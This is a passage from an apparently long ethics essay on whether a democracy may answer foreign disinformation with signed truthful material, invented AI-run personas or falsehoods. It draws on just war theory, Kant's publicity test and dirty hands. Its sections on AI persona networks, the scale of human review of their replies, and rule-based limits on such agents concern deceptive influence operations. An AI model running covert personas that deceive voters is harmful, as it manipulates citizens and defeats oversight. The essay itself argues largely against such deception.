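| Legitimate authority | A government with the right to decide | Preferably the UN Security Council, with exceptions for hard cases |
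| Discrimination | Soldiers may not aim at civilians, but may cause some unintended harm to them | There is less room for unintended harm, and no exception for emergencies |

The theory loosens the requirements of just cause and last resort and tightens nearly all the others. Its new criterion, probability of escalation, follows from the reason for using limited force, which is to avoid the unpredictable destruction of war. An action that would probably start a war loses that justification and has to meet the stricter rules for war. Leaders must also keep reassessing the risk because limited operations can expand, as in Libya in 2011, when NATO began with a no-fly zone to protect civilians and ended up pursuing regime change. Brunstetter and Braun allow one possible exception, for strikes that have a good chance of stopping a catastrophic use of weapons of mass destruction.

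Brunstetter developed the theory further in a 2021 book, *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force*. According to Christian Nikolaus Braun (not Megan Braun, Brunstetter's co-author) in *But Is It Good Enough?* (2022), its two maxims are a presumption against escalation and a predisposition towards maximal restraint. Leaders use the last resort test to decide whether they may use force at all, and a separate "Rubicon assessment" to decide whether a case calls for limited force or war. Since limited force can rarely bring about a just peace, Brunstetter has them settle for a "truncated victory", such as containing an urgent threat or using diplomacy alongside force to restore modest order.

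The historian Samuel Moyn gives the best reason to worry about permitting these operations. His *Humane*, which Christian Braun reviews together with Brunstetter's book, argues that force that seems humane is especially likely to last and spread. President Obama required near-certainty that a drone strike would kill no civilians, and Moyn thinks the strictness of this rule helped people stop asking whether the war should continue. Persuasion kills far fewer people than drones and costs much less, so it may be even easier to continue indefinitely. Many of the Pentagon's early news sites, for instance, kept running after their funding ended.

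### The dispute over redundancy

The philosopher Helen Frowe argues in *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* (2016) that the new theory is unnecessary because the traditional principles already permit and restrict limited force. She thinks Brunstetter and Braun see a gap only because they misread those principles. For example, proportionality already covers the risk of escalation, since a government must weigh the deaths in any war that a missile strike might start. Frowe also argues that the criteria for going to war apply throughout a conflict, so a special duty of reassessment would add little. Nor is a more precise weapon more discriminate, in her view, because discrimination depends on whom soldiers aim at, not on how many bystanders they hit.

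Brunstetter's *Jus ad Vim* (2016) replies that Brunstetter and Frowe disagree about what just war theory is. It describes Frowe as a "revisionist", who judges violence in war by the rights and responsibilities of individuals. Brunstetter starts instead from how states judge violence in practice, with one set of rules for police work and another for war, and finds a grey area between them. Frowe answers, in a response printed with the reply, that none of the objections depend on revisionism, and that even if the law neglects some uses of force, it doesn't follow that morality does. Frowe suspects that the project "allows us to invent convenient moral rules".

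Frowe's argument about escalation is stronger, because a government that weighs all the expected harms has already weighed the risk of escalation. A separate criterion may still help in practice by making officials assess escalation in writing, which they could skip in a general weighing of harms. The dispute matters to A mostly as a warning. If the ordinary principles cover limited force, the Latin name creates no new permission, and A can't justify its personas by pointing out that they fall short of war. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whom Brunstetter and Braun quote, has a related worry about the relaxed standard for just cause. He holds that political violence on any scale requires genuine reluctance, and he sees no need for a more permissive theory.

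### Whether persuasion is force

All of this concerns force, and A's campaign probably wouldn't use any. Brunstetter and Braun limit their theory to military action, leaving out even cyberattacks and sanctions. Lawyers generally assume that an armed attack involves physical destruction. *Influence War and Ethics* accepts talk of "information warfare" during an armed conflict but rejects it outside one, partly because the label tends to be hard to drop once institutions have organised around it. The label also suggests a coordinated enemy where there may be only a state broadcaster, some trolls and a few conspiracy theorists who repeat one another.

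A campaign in C also differs from a missile in that it achieves nothing unless people read it, believe it and act on it. But deception is partly like force, because the person deceived is acting on premises that someone else has falsified. Someone who votes against a candidate over an invented bribe has marked the ballot freely, but hasn't made the choice they thought they were making.

The just war criteria can apply to persuasion even if persuasion isn't force. They list the conditions under which someone may do something that is normally wrong, and that method isn't specific to violence. For example, a police force that sends an undercover officer into a gang should have a serious crime to investigate, approval from someone accountable, and a reason why ordinary detective work won't do. A's invented personas need the same kind of justification because deception is normally wrong, but its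 signed, truthful material doesn't because it wrongs nobody.

### Extending the theory to unarmed conflict

In *Soft War*, Gross, Meisels and Walzer observe that just war theory concentrates on killing and maiming and often overlooks other harms. The volume covers propaganda, sanctions, cyberattacks and "lawfare", the use of the law as a weapon. Walzer's *Forward* (2017) to the volume raises a recurring problem. Armies usually wear uniforms, but in soft war it can be hard to tell who is fighting and therefore who is a civilian. Walzer presumes that people may answer soft attacks only with equally soft ones, but he leaves open whether there could be exceptions. That presumption would stop country A from bombing the building where country B's operators work, but it doesn't imply that A may do to country C's citizens whatever B has done to them.

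Lucas (2021), in *State Sponsored Hacktivism and the Rise of 'Soft' War*, accepts that soft war, which for Lucas includes disinformation, isn't strictly war, and asks which rules of war should still apply to it. The candidates include requirements that the dispute be grave enough to justify ordinary force, that states always choose soft methods before violent ones, and that they do their utmost not to target civilians. Lucas doesn't expect a treaty, since the United States, Russia and China all oppose new law in this area. Norms might instead grow out of practice, as they did among Cold War spies, who came to share unwritten rules about prisoner exchanges and the treatment of captured agents.

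The comparison with spies offers limited encouragement because those rules protected agents. Both sides had agents to lose, so each had reason to be careful with the other's. The readers in C have no agents and no part in any such bargain. A and B could easily agree not to expose each other's staff or interfere in each other's elections, and still go on deceiving people in C.

Other philosophers have tried to adapt the theory more thoroughly. Some consider just war theory necessary but insufficient for information warfare and would combine it with information ethics, which treats damage to information as a moral harm in itself. Another proposal would let a democracy in peacetime send disinformation to culpable people, such as members of a hostile state's security agencies, but offer the general population only counter-narratives that are neither false nor manipulative. During a just war against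 that state, the democracy could sometimes deceive innocent civilians as well. Even this fairly permissive proposal wouldn't allow A's personas, because A is at peace and its audience is a partner's voters.

The obvious objection to adapting rules from war is that they permit too much. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* treats propaganda as a legitimate method of fighting. Propagandists may not pose as the Red Cross or incite war crimes, but there is little else they can't do. These rules are lax because they belong to a body of law that also governs bombing, and a false leaflet looks mild by comparison. If A applied them in peacetime, it could run thousands of fake citizens in C without breaking any of them. *Influence War and Ethics* argues more generally that calling something warfare permits a warlike response without the hard moral work of justifying it. Anyone who adapts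 just war theory should therefore keep its demand for justification and drop the permissions that make sense only in war.

### A's cause and intention

B's covert campaign is wrong because it deceives people. *Influence War and Ethics* rejects the popular view that foreign influence is wrong because it comes from foreigners and so undermines a people's right to govern itself. Foreign material can't spread unless citizens take it up and pass it on, and ideas cross borders so often that nobody can sort them by nationality. If deception is what makes the campaign wrong, then B's victims are the deceived readers in C, and A's cause is to help them. It is hard to see how A would help those readers by using a persona that deceives them too.

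The causes that Brunstetter and Braun list all involve violence or the threat of it, so a network of fake accounts would not qualify without a further argument. Bjola, in *The Ethics of Countering Digital Propaganda*, tries to supply one. Bjola writes about states responding to campaigns against themselves, and asks whether the state has suffered harm, whether it has the standing to respond, and whether its response fits. These parallel just cause, legitimate authority and proportionality. Because the harm from disinformation often becomes visible only afterwards, Bjola lets the frequency of an adversary's operations help decide how far a state may go:

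- If disinformation is rare and the harm diffuse, the state should keep to defensive measures such as exposing the campaign.
- If it is frequent and the harm plausibly serious, the state may act against the direct perpetrators.
- If it is very frequent and great harm is reasonably certain, the state may act against the perpetrators and the decision-makers behind them, even at some risk to people who aren't liable.

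Frequency is a poor substitute for harm, especially now that AI makes constant posting easy. B could run 10,000 accounts that nobody reads, and a rule based on frequency would still move A up the scale. Even the top level doesn't cover what A has in mind. Bjola's model for offensive action is the joint operation by the European Union, Canada and the United States against media outlets linked to the Islamic State. That operation targeted the propagandists, and the risk to bystanders was a side effect, whereas A's personas work only by fooling bystanders.

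Bjola also wants the injured state to document the harm without exaggeration and to give the accused a chance to answer. After the poisoning of the former Russian officer Sergei Skripal in England, the British government set out its case and invited Russia to explain itself, and Bjola thinks this helped Britain win over its allies. A could do the same with evidence of B's fake accounts. Readers in C would then know about B's campaign, which would remove part of A's cause for covert action.

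Even if A's cause is good enough, it would justify only undoing B's deception, not getting A's preferred candidate elected. That limit makes right intention easier to check. If A is honestly correcting the record, it will correct all of B's falsehoods, including those about politicians A dislikes, and it will stop when B's campaign ends. Entorno Diario would do badly on this test, since its steady criticism of China looks more like a contest with a rival than a service to readers in Colombia. PRISONBREAK's calls for Iranians to overthrow their government were even further from the modest aims that Brunstetter allows.

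### Secret authority

A secret operation has trouble meeting the requirement of legitimate authority. Brunstetter and Braun would like the Security Council to approve most uses of limited force, and they treat broad support among states as a sign that an action is justified. A can't ask the Council's fifteen members to approve invented neighbours in C and expect the operation to stay secret. Consent from C would help more. The Yemeni government consented to American drone strikes in Yemen, which changes the legal position, but Brunstetter and Braun stress that consent doesn't guarantee respect for the rights of people living there.

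Consent is a weaker justification in C because a vote is approaching. The government that A would ask is probably competing in that vote, and it can hardly waive its own voters' right not to be deceived about it. Agreement from the opposition as well, or from an independent electoral commission, would be better evidence that A was not simply helping a friendly government. But the more people in C who know about the personas, the sooner the operation is likely to leak to the press.

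In A, a minister can sign an order and a committee of legislators can examine it behind closed doors. That gives the operation some legitimacy in the eyes of A's citizens, but neither the minister nor the committee answers to the people of C. Lucas applies a stricter standard to hacktivists and whistleblowers, who often believe they are acting for the public. He argues that it must be possible in principle to bring their actions before the public for judgement, and he thinks vigilantes usually fail this test. It would be odd to hold a state with a large intelligence budget to a lower standard than these individuals. The claim that everything a democracy does must survive publicity is broader, and it is the main support for the view that only open persuasion is permissible.

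It can be hard to establish even who is in charge, as with La Tilde. An operation fails every version of this criterion if no named official will take responsibility for it.

### Last resort

A can try many other things before it creates fake personas. It can publish what it knows about B's accounts, ask platforms to remove them, pay for honest reporting in C's languages, or support people in C who already do this work. Bjola describes several such efforts. The European Union has a task force that exposes Russian disinformation, the Ukrainian organisation StopFake checks claims, and some 5,000 Lithuanian volunteers known as the Elves hunt for trolls and fake accounts. Open rebuttal has weaknesses, since people distrust governments and a denial can spread the rumour it denies. But the Elves and StopFake aren't governments, so A doesn't have to choose between speaking as a foreign ministry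 and posing as a nurse.

Defenders of the personas might answer that a state needn't exhaust every alternative when time is short. If B releases a fabricated recording three days before the vote, a careful rebuttal could come too late. But credible personas also take time to build, and PRISONBREAK's accounts were more than a year old before they posted much. To have personas ready, A would have to start building them months earlier, before it knew whether it would need them and while every open measure was still available. A could buy ready-made accounts, but most of those that IntelEye bought didn't work, and an account that changes character just before an election invites scrutiny.

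The problem is worse with AI personas because they are far more convenient than drones, which Brunstetter and Braun complained had become the default because they were convenient. The suggestion that states should choose soft methods before violent ones could encourage the same habit. Nobody is proposing an air strike on C, so a fake Facebook profile should be compared with signed material, not with an air strike that makes it seem restrained. Last resort then requires A to show that signed material has failed or certainly would fail.

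### Escalation at machine speed

Brunstetter and Braun define escalation as a slide into war, which A's posts are unlikely to start. The more realistic dangers of persuasion are that A and B will answer each other's fakes with more fakes, and that a message will send people into the street at a dangerous moment. PRISONBREAK's call for a march on Evin Prison did not start a war, but it could have got someone killed. The criterion, adapted for persuasion, should therefore count violence of any size and retaliation against C's citizens.

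Jus ad vim, the ethics of force short of war, assumes that leaders can keep reassessing an operation. That was reasonable for a no-fly zone, but AI changes who can notice when an operation needs reassessing, and jus ad vim gives no guidance on speed. *Automated Influence and the Challenge of Cognitive Security* (Rajtmajer and Susser, 2020) argued that existing ethical frameworks did not address the questions that AI-driven influence raises.

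Suppose, for illustration, that A runs 1,000 personas and each sends 40 replies a day, or 40,000 in all. An official who spends 30 seconds reviewing each reply gets through 960 in an eight-hour day, so A needs 42 officials. A can afford that, but 30 seconds is hardly enough to read one message, let alone the argument that led to it. If reading the whole exchange takes five minutes, each official manages 96 replies a day and A needs 417 officials, the staff that AI was supposed to save. The replies would also arrive hours late, after the conversation had ended.

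A could approve limits instead of reviewing each message. It could bar the agents from mentioning gatherings, weapons or polling places, cap the number of posts, and have the system stop when replies turn violent. These are sensible precautions for any government using AI to talk to the public, and they would catch the crudest failures, but they won't catch a persona that follows every rule while persuading a frightened man that his neighbours are plotting against him. It is also unclear whether governments want the slower process of reviewing each message. US Special Operations Command wants to influence people in real time and says that humans decide. It can do both only if humans set the limits and leave the messages to the machine.

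If B's agents began responding to A's, the spiral could start without any official on either side choosing it. Discovery of A's operation could do similar damage, because B could truthfully tell C's voters that A was interfering in their election, and honest criticism of B would then look like another of A's inventions.

### Which options survive

Signed, truthful publication passes easily, because it isn't the kind of act that needs special permission, though A should still check its intentions.

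The falsehoods about B's allies fail the requirement of just cause. A's only plausible cause is to protect people in C from deception, and new lies about the facts can't do that. A might still have a case for deceiving B's own operators, but only if the lie reached no one else.

The invented personas are easier to justify than the falsehoods, and these rules could conceivably permit them. A would need good evidence that B's campaign was doing serious harm, and that exposing and openly rebutting it had failed. It would also need approval from named officials and from someone in C with no stake in the result, limits that its staff could enforce, and a set date for closing the accounts. None of the American or Israeli operations described so far comes close to meeting these conditions.

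Even then, A would still have to meet the two criteria that decide most cases, proportionality and discrimination. Proportionality requires that the good A can expect outweigh the campaign's other effects. Discrimination limits whom A may deceive, which on Skerker's view depends on whether those people are morally liable to deception. Brunstetter and Braun make discrimination stricter short of war than in war, so A can't treat the deceived voters as collateral damage, especially since the personas work by fooling them.

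## The case for open and truthful persuasion only

Some people would reject A's invented neighbours whatever the safeguards. They hold that a democracy may try to persuade foreigners only under its own name and with true content, and they count misleading omissions as untruthful. A government that follows this rule can still take sides, campaign and use humour. The rule needs both conditions because an open source can spread terrible lies. Skerker gives the example of Rwanda's Hutu Power party, whose radio station claimed in the early 1990s that Tutsis planned to seize power, and urged the massacres that became a genocide.

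### Deception and self-rule

Skerker argues that deception violates a person's right to honest dealing, and that it is in one respect worse than robbery because the victim doesn't know what is happening. Deceived people think they are acting in their own interest while they use their own reasoning to carry out the deceiver's aims.

This wrong remains even when the content is true. Suppose a voter in C reads a post, apparently written by a nurse in the next town, that accurately describes B's loans to a local politician. If the post had been signed by the foreign ministry that wrote it, the voter would have asked what the ministry wanted and what it had left out, but because she thinks a nurse wrote it, she has no reason to ask.

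Covert interference also wrongs C's people as a group. A self-governing people settles its disagreements by arguing and then voting, and citizens give weight to one another's opinions partly because they will all live under the result. A uses fake personas to claim that weight for people who don't exist. Even a citizen who never saw the posts has lost something, because they may have changed the outcome of a vote that binds her.

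*Influence War and Ethics* denies that foreign influence threatens self-rule, and *Protecting Democracy by Commingling Polities* argues for accepting foreign influence, and even interference, in democratic processes. Both give good reasons to let foreigners join the debate, but much weaker reasons to let them conceal who they are, because C's voters can adopt any signed foreign argument they find convincing.

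### The publicity test

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the rule behind it is incompatible with publicity, a test for political action that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) examines in detail. Passing the test does not show that an action is right, since an unjust rule might also be compatible with publicity.

Skerker, drawing on the philosophers Christopher Kutz, Dennis Thompson and David Luban, argues that deception by a liberal state is presumptively wrong. Such a state claims the right to coerce its citizens because they consent to its government, and they can't consent to what it hides from them. Elections don't solve this problem, because voters need information to judge a government's performance, as Rahul Sagar points out in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. Governments can keep law secret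 as well as operations. Kutz's 2009 paper responded to secret legal opinions written inside the US Department of Justice.

Applying the test to every detail would forbid far too much. A raid on the mafia would fail if the police announced the date, but that doesn't make a secret raid unjust. Thompson proposes publishing the rules that permit secrecy while keeping the particular secrets. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, reaches a similar position by a different argument. People disagree about which government information they need, so legislatures have to decide, and a law that gives citizens access to some information also defines what the state may withhold.

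A could take this advice and pass a public law letting officials use false identities abroad against hostile campaigns. A's citizens could then debate the law, which they can't do when approval happens behind closed doors. But C's voters, whom A would deceive, would still have no say.

Whether a rule passes also depends on its wording, and Luban notes that more general rules pass more easily. "A protects its partners' elections" would offend nobody, but "A will pose as your neighbours before you vote if it thinks B is doing so" would lead people in C to block unfamiliar accounts and demand their removal. Luban suggests that when publicity would defeat a plan, this is a sign of injustice only if the people who would defeat it have good moral grounds. This explains why the police may keep a raid secret from gangsters, who have no such grounds for hiding, while A may not keep its personas secret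 from voters, who have good grounds for refusing to be fooled.

The plan might still work after being announced, since people fall for frauds that their banks have warned them about, but that wouldn't show the plan was just. In one of Kant's own examples, a ruler can safely announce that he will execute rebels because nobody is strong enough to resist him.

A could also promise to reveal everything after the vote. *Liberty, Secrecy, and the Right of Assessment* defends a duty of this kind, under which a government that can't be fully open must later justify any interference with fundamental rights. Expecting disclosure would probably make officials more careful. But C's voters would learn who had been talking to them only when they could no longer change their votes.

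Kantian philosophers disagree about whether these standards should give way when the other side is evil. Christine Korsgaard argues that people may sometimes sidestep the moral law in the face of evil. Zinkin (2016), in *Making the Ideal Real*, replies that the way to deal with evil is publicity. This advice is also practical against fake accounts, because exposure removes the disguise they depend on.

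### What governments can do openly

Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, is the best-known example of attributed persuasion. Its charter commits it to reliable news, a balanced account of American thought and institutions, and a clear presentation of American policy. Skerker considers its broadcasts "largely unproblematic". They can endanger listeners in repressive countries, but those listeners know who runs the station and can decide whether to take the risk, unlike someone chatting with one of A's personas.

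Openly attributed persuasion can be informal. The French foreign ministry's French Response account often uses sarcasm and internet humour, according to the Washington Examiner's *How America can fight back against enemy propaganda*.

Governments and companies can also expose an adversary's campaign. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes one that OpenAI revealed in 2026. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed research body that listed experts who had never heard of it. OpenAI shared its findings with Meta, which disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. After the exposure, the institute issued a heated denial and kept publishing.

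Exposure can also do harm if it is too vague. In testimony published by Brookings (2023), Brandt warned that public awareness of fakes can make people distrust even trustworthy sources, and that some people were already disregarding real images of the conflict in Gaza. A should therefore name particular accounts and publish the evidence against them. Merely warning C's voters that anything they see might be fake would help B.

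A third instrument is publishing declassified intelligence. In early 2022 the United States and Britain released intelligence about Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine, including an alleged plan to film a staged attack as a pretext. Russia invaded anyway, but by then many people abroad expected it to fabricate an excuse. Published intelligence can be badly wrong, as the two governments' claims about Iraqi weapons were in 2003, but because they had made those claims under their own names, people knew whom to blame.

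### The American retreat since 2025

The United States has badly weakened its own means of open persuasion. Until 15 March 2025, Voice of America worked in 49 languages. After an executive order by President Trump, its parent agency put 1,042 employees on leave and suspended broadcasting. According to Save VOA's *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, compiled by campaigners for the broadcaster, it was working in only eight languages in October 2026, when its main English website resumed after nearly 19 months. English broadcasts had not returned. The State Department's inspector general found that the parent agency couldn't show it had sufficiently considered the costs and benefits of its cuts.

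Courts have ruled against the government. In March 2026 Judge Royce Lamberth ordered it to reverse the cuts, and in September he was still asking its lawyers why they had refused to tell him what had happened to the agency. In November an appeals court held that officials had illegally fired the director, Michael Abramowitz, because his dismissal required the approval of an independent, bipartisan board. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026), reports that officials had justified dismantling the networks by objecting to their content. The committee argued in court that editorial independence is essential to the broadcasters' credibility. Editorial independence also matters ethically, because listeners learn little from an honest label if politicians can secretly dictate the news.

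These cuts were still in force when the United States went to war with Iran. McNeil reported for the Associated Press that Voice of America kept broadcasting in Farsi with a skeleton staff. Radio Farda, the Persian service of the American-funded Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, also survived. Raufoglu reports in *As Iran Threatens Radio Farda And Other Media* that Iran's armed forces have threatened to list the station as a potential military target.

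The offices that exposed foreign campaigns have shrunk too. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, describes significant cuts at the FBI, the State Department and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, an intelligence office that Brandt used to direct. According to Brandt's Council on Foreign Relations biography, which is not a neutral source, the centre shared more information with Americans during the 2024 election cycle than in any earlier one.

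Congress gave the broadcasters' parent agency $653 million for the 2026 fiscal year, over three times what the Pentagon requested for its military information support operations, so lack of money doesn't explain the retreat from open broadcasting. A government that shuts down its open channels can't justify covert ones by saying that open persuasion failed.

### What policy writers recommend

Several policy writers want democracies to fight disinformation campaigns harder without lying. In *Democratic Offense Against Disinformation* (2020), Alina Polyakova and Daniel Fried proposed sanctions and cyber operations against the people who run such campaigns, along with support for independent media, and advised against spreading disinformation in return.

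In June 2026, Brandt addressed a newer problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back*. During the war, Iranian embassies mocked President Trump under their own names, and pro-Iranian producers made AI videos with Lego-style figures. Exposure can't hurt an embassy that already posts openly, and a "made with AI" label is useless on a cartoon that nobody takes for real footage. Brandt recommends regular threat reports from AI companies, exposure and disruption of the hidden parts of Iran's network, and truthful information about repression in Iran. An essay in the Indian newspaper DT Next adds that American public diplomacy should be as clever and shareable as the material it answers. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* calls for labels on state-sponsored posts, which would have to include posts sponsored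 by the U.S. government.

Iran's success suggests that a government doesn't have to hide to get an audience. In the first fifty days of the war, its official accounts on X drew roughly 900 million views and 76 million shares, up from 4.3 million shares in the previous fifty days. The main X accounts of the Pentagon-linked network that includes Al-Fassel drew less than a tenth as many views, and probably used paid promotion. But a war attracts attention that A's peacetime posts wouldn't get, and Brandt cautions that reach doesn't necessarily indicate persuasion. Some of Iran's effort was also less open than it seemed. The channel behind the Lego videos first presented itself as independent, but a representative later described the Iranian regime as a customer.

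Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024), in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, come close to an open-only rule but leave exceptions. They think democracies should largely avoid deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI) because a government caught faking one thing loses credibility on everything else, and because wrongdoers can exploit the confusion to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. But they would let a government release clearly labelled deepfakes to teach people how easy they are to make, or to illustrate reported atrocities. They also leave room for an unlabelled deepfake in a grave and imminent emergency, such as a video shown to a single leader on the eve of an invasion in which one of his generals appears disloyal.

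Before approving any deepfake, officials would ask whether it could change events, how many people would see it, how the adversary might react, and whether investigators could trace it. A working group run by the White House would decide. Its members would come from the defence, justice, state and treasury departments and the intelligence director's office. Byman and colleagues suggest adding a civil society member with a security clearance, since security agencies tend to overlook domestic effects.

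These are sensible questions, and A's personas would do badly on the one about audience size because they would address a whole electorate. Everyone on the committee would be American, so nobody on it would speak for the foreigners who would see the video. The labelled atrocity film is also risky, because anyone can crop out a label, and a government accused of massacre could then point to the film as proof that the witnesses had invented everything.

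### When censors block the honest source

A democracy that persuades only openly may be unable to reach some audiences. Several Warsaw Pact governments blocked Voice of America because it was American, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards jam foreign radio and satellite news, according to the Middle East Forum. If only a disguised message can get through, requiring openness seems to reward censorship.

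The objection has no force in C, where people can read foreign news freely. It is weaker than it looks even in Iran, because a government can hide a message from the censor while still telling the reader who sent it. It can put its broadcasts on mirror sites, pay for tools that get around blocks, or send files that open with the broadcaster's name.

A signature is harder to require in countries where the police may jail a person for possessing anything with an American name on it. An unsigned leaflet seems defensible there if its contents are true, because readers can see that it names no author and judge it accordingly. Posing as a real local publication, as the CIA did with forged East German magazines, keeps them from doing so and needs a stronger justification. Defenders of open persuasion should therefore allow a missing name where a true one would put readers or sources in danger, but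 that exception wouldn't cover an invented persona, such as a fictional nurse.

### Fabre's case for subverting elections

In *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* (2018), the philosopher Cécile Fabre challenges the self-rule argument. Fabre starts from the view that people everywhere have equally strong duties to respect one another's human rights. On this view, people have democratic rights only so far as using them makes them more likely to respect human rights, including those of foreigners. Nobody has a right to authorise mass violations of human rights. Voters who try to do so forfeit their claim to a free and fair election, and an outside state that thwarts them does not wrong them.

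Fabre imagines a country called Blue, whose president, Jones, has invaded part of a neighbouring state and will continue if he is re-elected. His rival, Smith, would negotiate. Fabre thinks the neighbour is morally permitted to run propaganda in Blue, threaten to escalate, help Smith's campaign and, more controversially, tamper with the voting. The real-world parallel is Yugoslavia's 2000 presidential election, when Slobodan Milošević, already indicted for crimes against humanity, faced an opposition that had extensive foreign help.

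Some of Jones's voters may not know what he plans. Fabre argues that those who would abandon him if they knew ought to welcome the interference, and that those who would back him anyway have forfeited their rights. Others may vote for him reluctantly, because Smith would slash welfare. Fabre accepts that interference may infringe these voters' rights, but compares it to a justified war that harms innocent bystanders.

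This is a good argument against an absolute ban. If an election is likely to keep a mass killer in power, it's hard to believe that lying to his supporters is worse than letting him win. But the argument applies to few peacetime operations. Nothing suggests that any candidate in C plans atrocities. If voters have been misled about a candidate, a foreign government can simply publish his plans under its own name. And A's personas would deceive the supporters of every candidate, most of whom haven't forfeited any rights. Even in the Yugoslav case, the American help that Fabre mentions was technical assistance with polling and campaign research, which didn't require fake citizens.

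Fabre claims only that subversion has a justification, which other considerations may outweigh. One such consideration is that disinformation and hacking might create enough distrust to wholly undermine democracy. Leveringhaus (2021), in *Beyond Military Humanitarian Intervention*, examines the proposal critically, with particular attention to technology. Skerker holds that states must not subvert one another's fair elections even to defend themselves. A practical danger is that any government, including B's, can convince itself that the candidate it dislikes threatens human rights.

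### Whether an AI speaker should identify itself

The demand that persuaders use their true names predates chatbots. Whether it now requires A to disclose its use of AI depends on what people would believe without that disclosure.

A signed article probably needs to name only the state behind it, unless it carries the byline of an invented reporter. Foreign ministries have long had unnamed staff draft their statements, and readers hold the ministry responsible regardless of who wrote them.

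Conversation is different, because people who argue online usually assume that a person is listening and might be persuaded in turn. A's chatbot should therefore say at the start that it is an AI working for A, and answer truthfully when asked. Realistic pictures and presenters, unlike cartoons, also need a label, because viewers take them as evidence that an event happened or that a person exists.

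Officials might object that labelling messages as AI-generated makes people dismiss accurate information. Some readers probably do distrust AI for poor reasons, but they are entitled to judge for themselves. If a message works only while readers don't know it comes from an AI, part of its effect comes from a false belief.

Disclosing that an account is run by AI isn't enough. If the account hides its link to A, it still deceives people about whose interests it serves. Even a fully labelled chatbot can manipulate a user, for instance by working out what frightens them and bringing it up repeatedly. Because nobody else sees these conversations, A should publish the instructions it gives the system and let outside researchers test it. That would apply the publicity test to the rules the system actually follows without exposing users' private messages.

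### What A may do

This position permits only one of A's three options, the signed, truthful material. A's name must appear on every post where readers will see it, not behind a link at the foot of a website. La Tilde fails that requirement, though its operators could fix the label in an afternoon. Any chatbot A uses must also identify itself.

The invented personas are impermissible even if every post is true, because they deceive voters about who is speaking and give A a hidden part in a decision that belongs to C's people. A public law in A wouldn't fix this, because the people it affects most had no vote on it. The falsehoods about B's allies would be wrong even if A published them under its own name.

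The rule should allow exceptions for readers who would be imprisoned for reading material with a foreign name on it, and perhaps for an election that a mass murderer would otherwise win. A faces neither situation in C, where it can publish what it knows about B's campaign under its own name before the vote.

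## The case that it is wrong but sometimes necessary

A minister in A might accept the whole argument for open persuasion, agree that invented neighbours would wrong C's voters, and still think that one day she ought to approve them. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, in which a leader may be right, all things considered, to do something that remains morally wrong. Skerker's test identifies presumptively immoral operations, but he doesn't settle whether a liberal state could ever be justified, all things considered, in carrying one out.

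### Walzer's two cases

The phrase "dirty hands" comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. In *Political Action*, Michael Walzer (1973) answered that nobody can, and gave two examples.

In one of Walzer's examples, a decent candidate needs a dishonest ward boss's help to win an election. In return, the boss wants school construction contracts for the next four years. The candidate hates the idea, perhaps because he doubts his own motives or knows that people support him because they believe he would refuse. Walzer thinks that if enough depends on the election, the candidate's supporters should hope he makes the deal, and should want him in particular to make it because he has scruples about it.

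In the other example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war and flies to the colony to negotiate. Officials there ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader, who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. The bombs will go off within 24 hours. The politician orders the torture, although he believes that torture is always wrong.

Walzer thinks the politician was right to order the torture but still wronged the prisoner, who did not deserve it whatever he had done. In Walzer's view, the politician is therefore guilty, and feeling sad is not enough. He has committed a particular crime and should receive a particular penalty.

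Walzer looks for that penalty in three older accounts. Machiavelli's prince, who learns "how not to be good", wins glory if he succeeds, and Machiavelli names no penalty for the wrong he does. Max Weber's politician suffers inwardly, but he decides how much, and Walzer suspects that some of these politicians are hypocrites. Albert Camus's Russian assassins accept execution for their killings. Walzer prefers Camus's view because it makes people think about what punishment would fit the crime, but he admits that there is hardly anyone to punish a politician who breaks moral rules for reasons of state.

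### What sets it apart from a justification

People who justify an act normally deny that they were at fault, while people who excuse it admit fault. Under the adapted just war rules, a minister who met every condition for using personas would be justified and could have a clear conscience. A minister with dirty hands also has good reasons for what she did, but she still owes something to the people she deceived.

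The doctrine also differs from plain consequentialism, which judges acts by their results alone. A consequentialist would tell Walzer's politician that if the torture prevented enough deaths, he did nothing wrong. Some consequentialists add that guilt is useful, since politicians who feel it will break good rules less often. Walzer replies that people can't feel guilty merely because guilt is useful. Once the politician accepts that he is innocent, his guilt will probably fade, along with its benefits.

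Walzer later made the doctrine much narrower, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* explains. In 1977 he argued that a "supreme emergency" justified Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory looked likely, although the bombing deliberately killed civilians. By 2004 he held that leaders may dirty their hands only when the survival of their community is at stake, a test that neither of his 1973 cases would pass.

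A's minister wouldn't pass it either, because B's campaign threatens a vote and perhaps C's foreign policy, but not C's existence. She could try to stretch the test. C. A. J. Coady points out in the entry that Walzer doesn't separate the death of a community's members from the loss of its way of life, and an official who calls disinformation a threat to democracy itself could claim that almost any campaign threatens a way of life. The minister would do better to rely on the 1973 version. The ward boss's deal resembles her plan, since both interfere with an election for the sake of a good result, though the candidate's voters can vote him out and C's voters can't remove her.

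### Whether the idea makes sense

The philosopher Kai Nielsen calls dirty hands a conceptual confusion. He argues that if torturing the prisoner was the lesser of two evils, then it was the right thing to do, and an act can't be both right and wrong. The politician will feel guilty, but in Nielsen's view that doesn't mean he did wrong.

Defenders have two main replies. The first is that morality contains more than one kind of demand. The prisoner has a right not to be tortured, the people in the apartments need protection, and meeting the more urgent demand doesn't cancel the other. The second is that the conflict is between morality and something outside it, such as the survival of the state. Coady thinks this makes the doctrine coherent but possibly false, since morality may forbid what survival seems to require.

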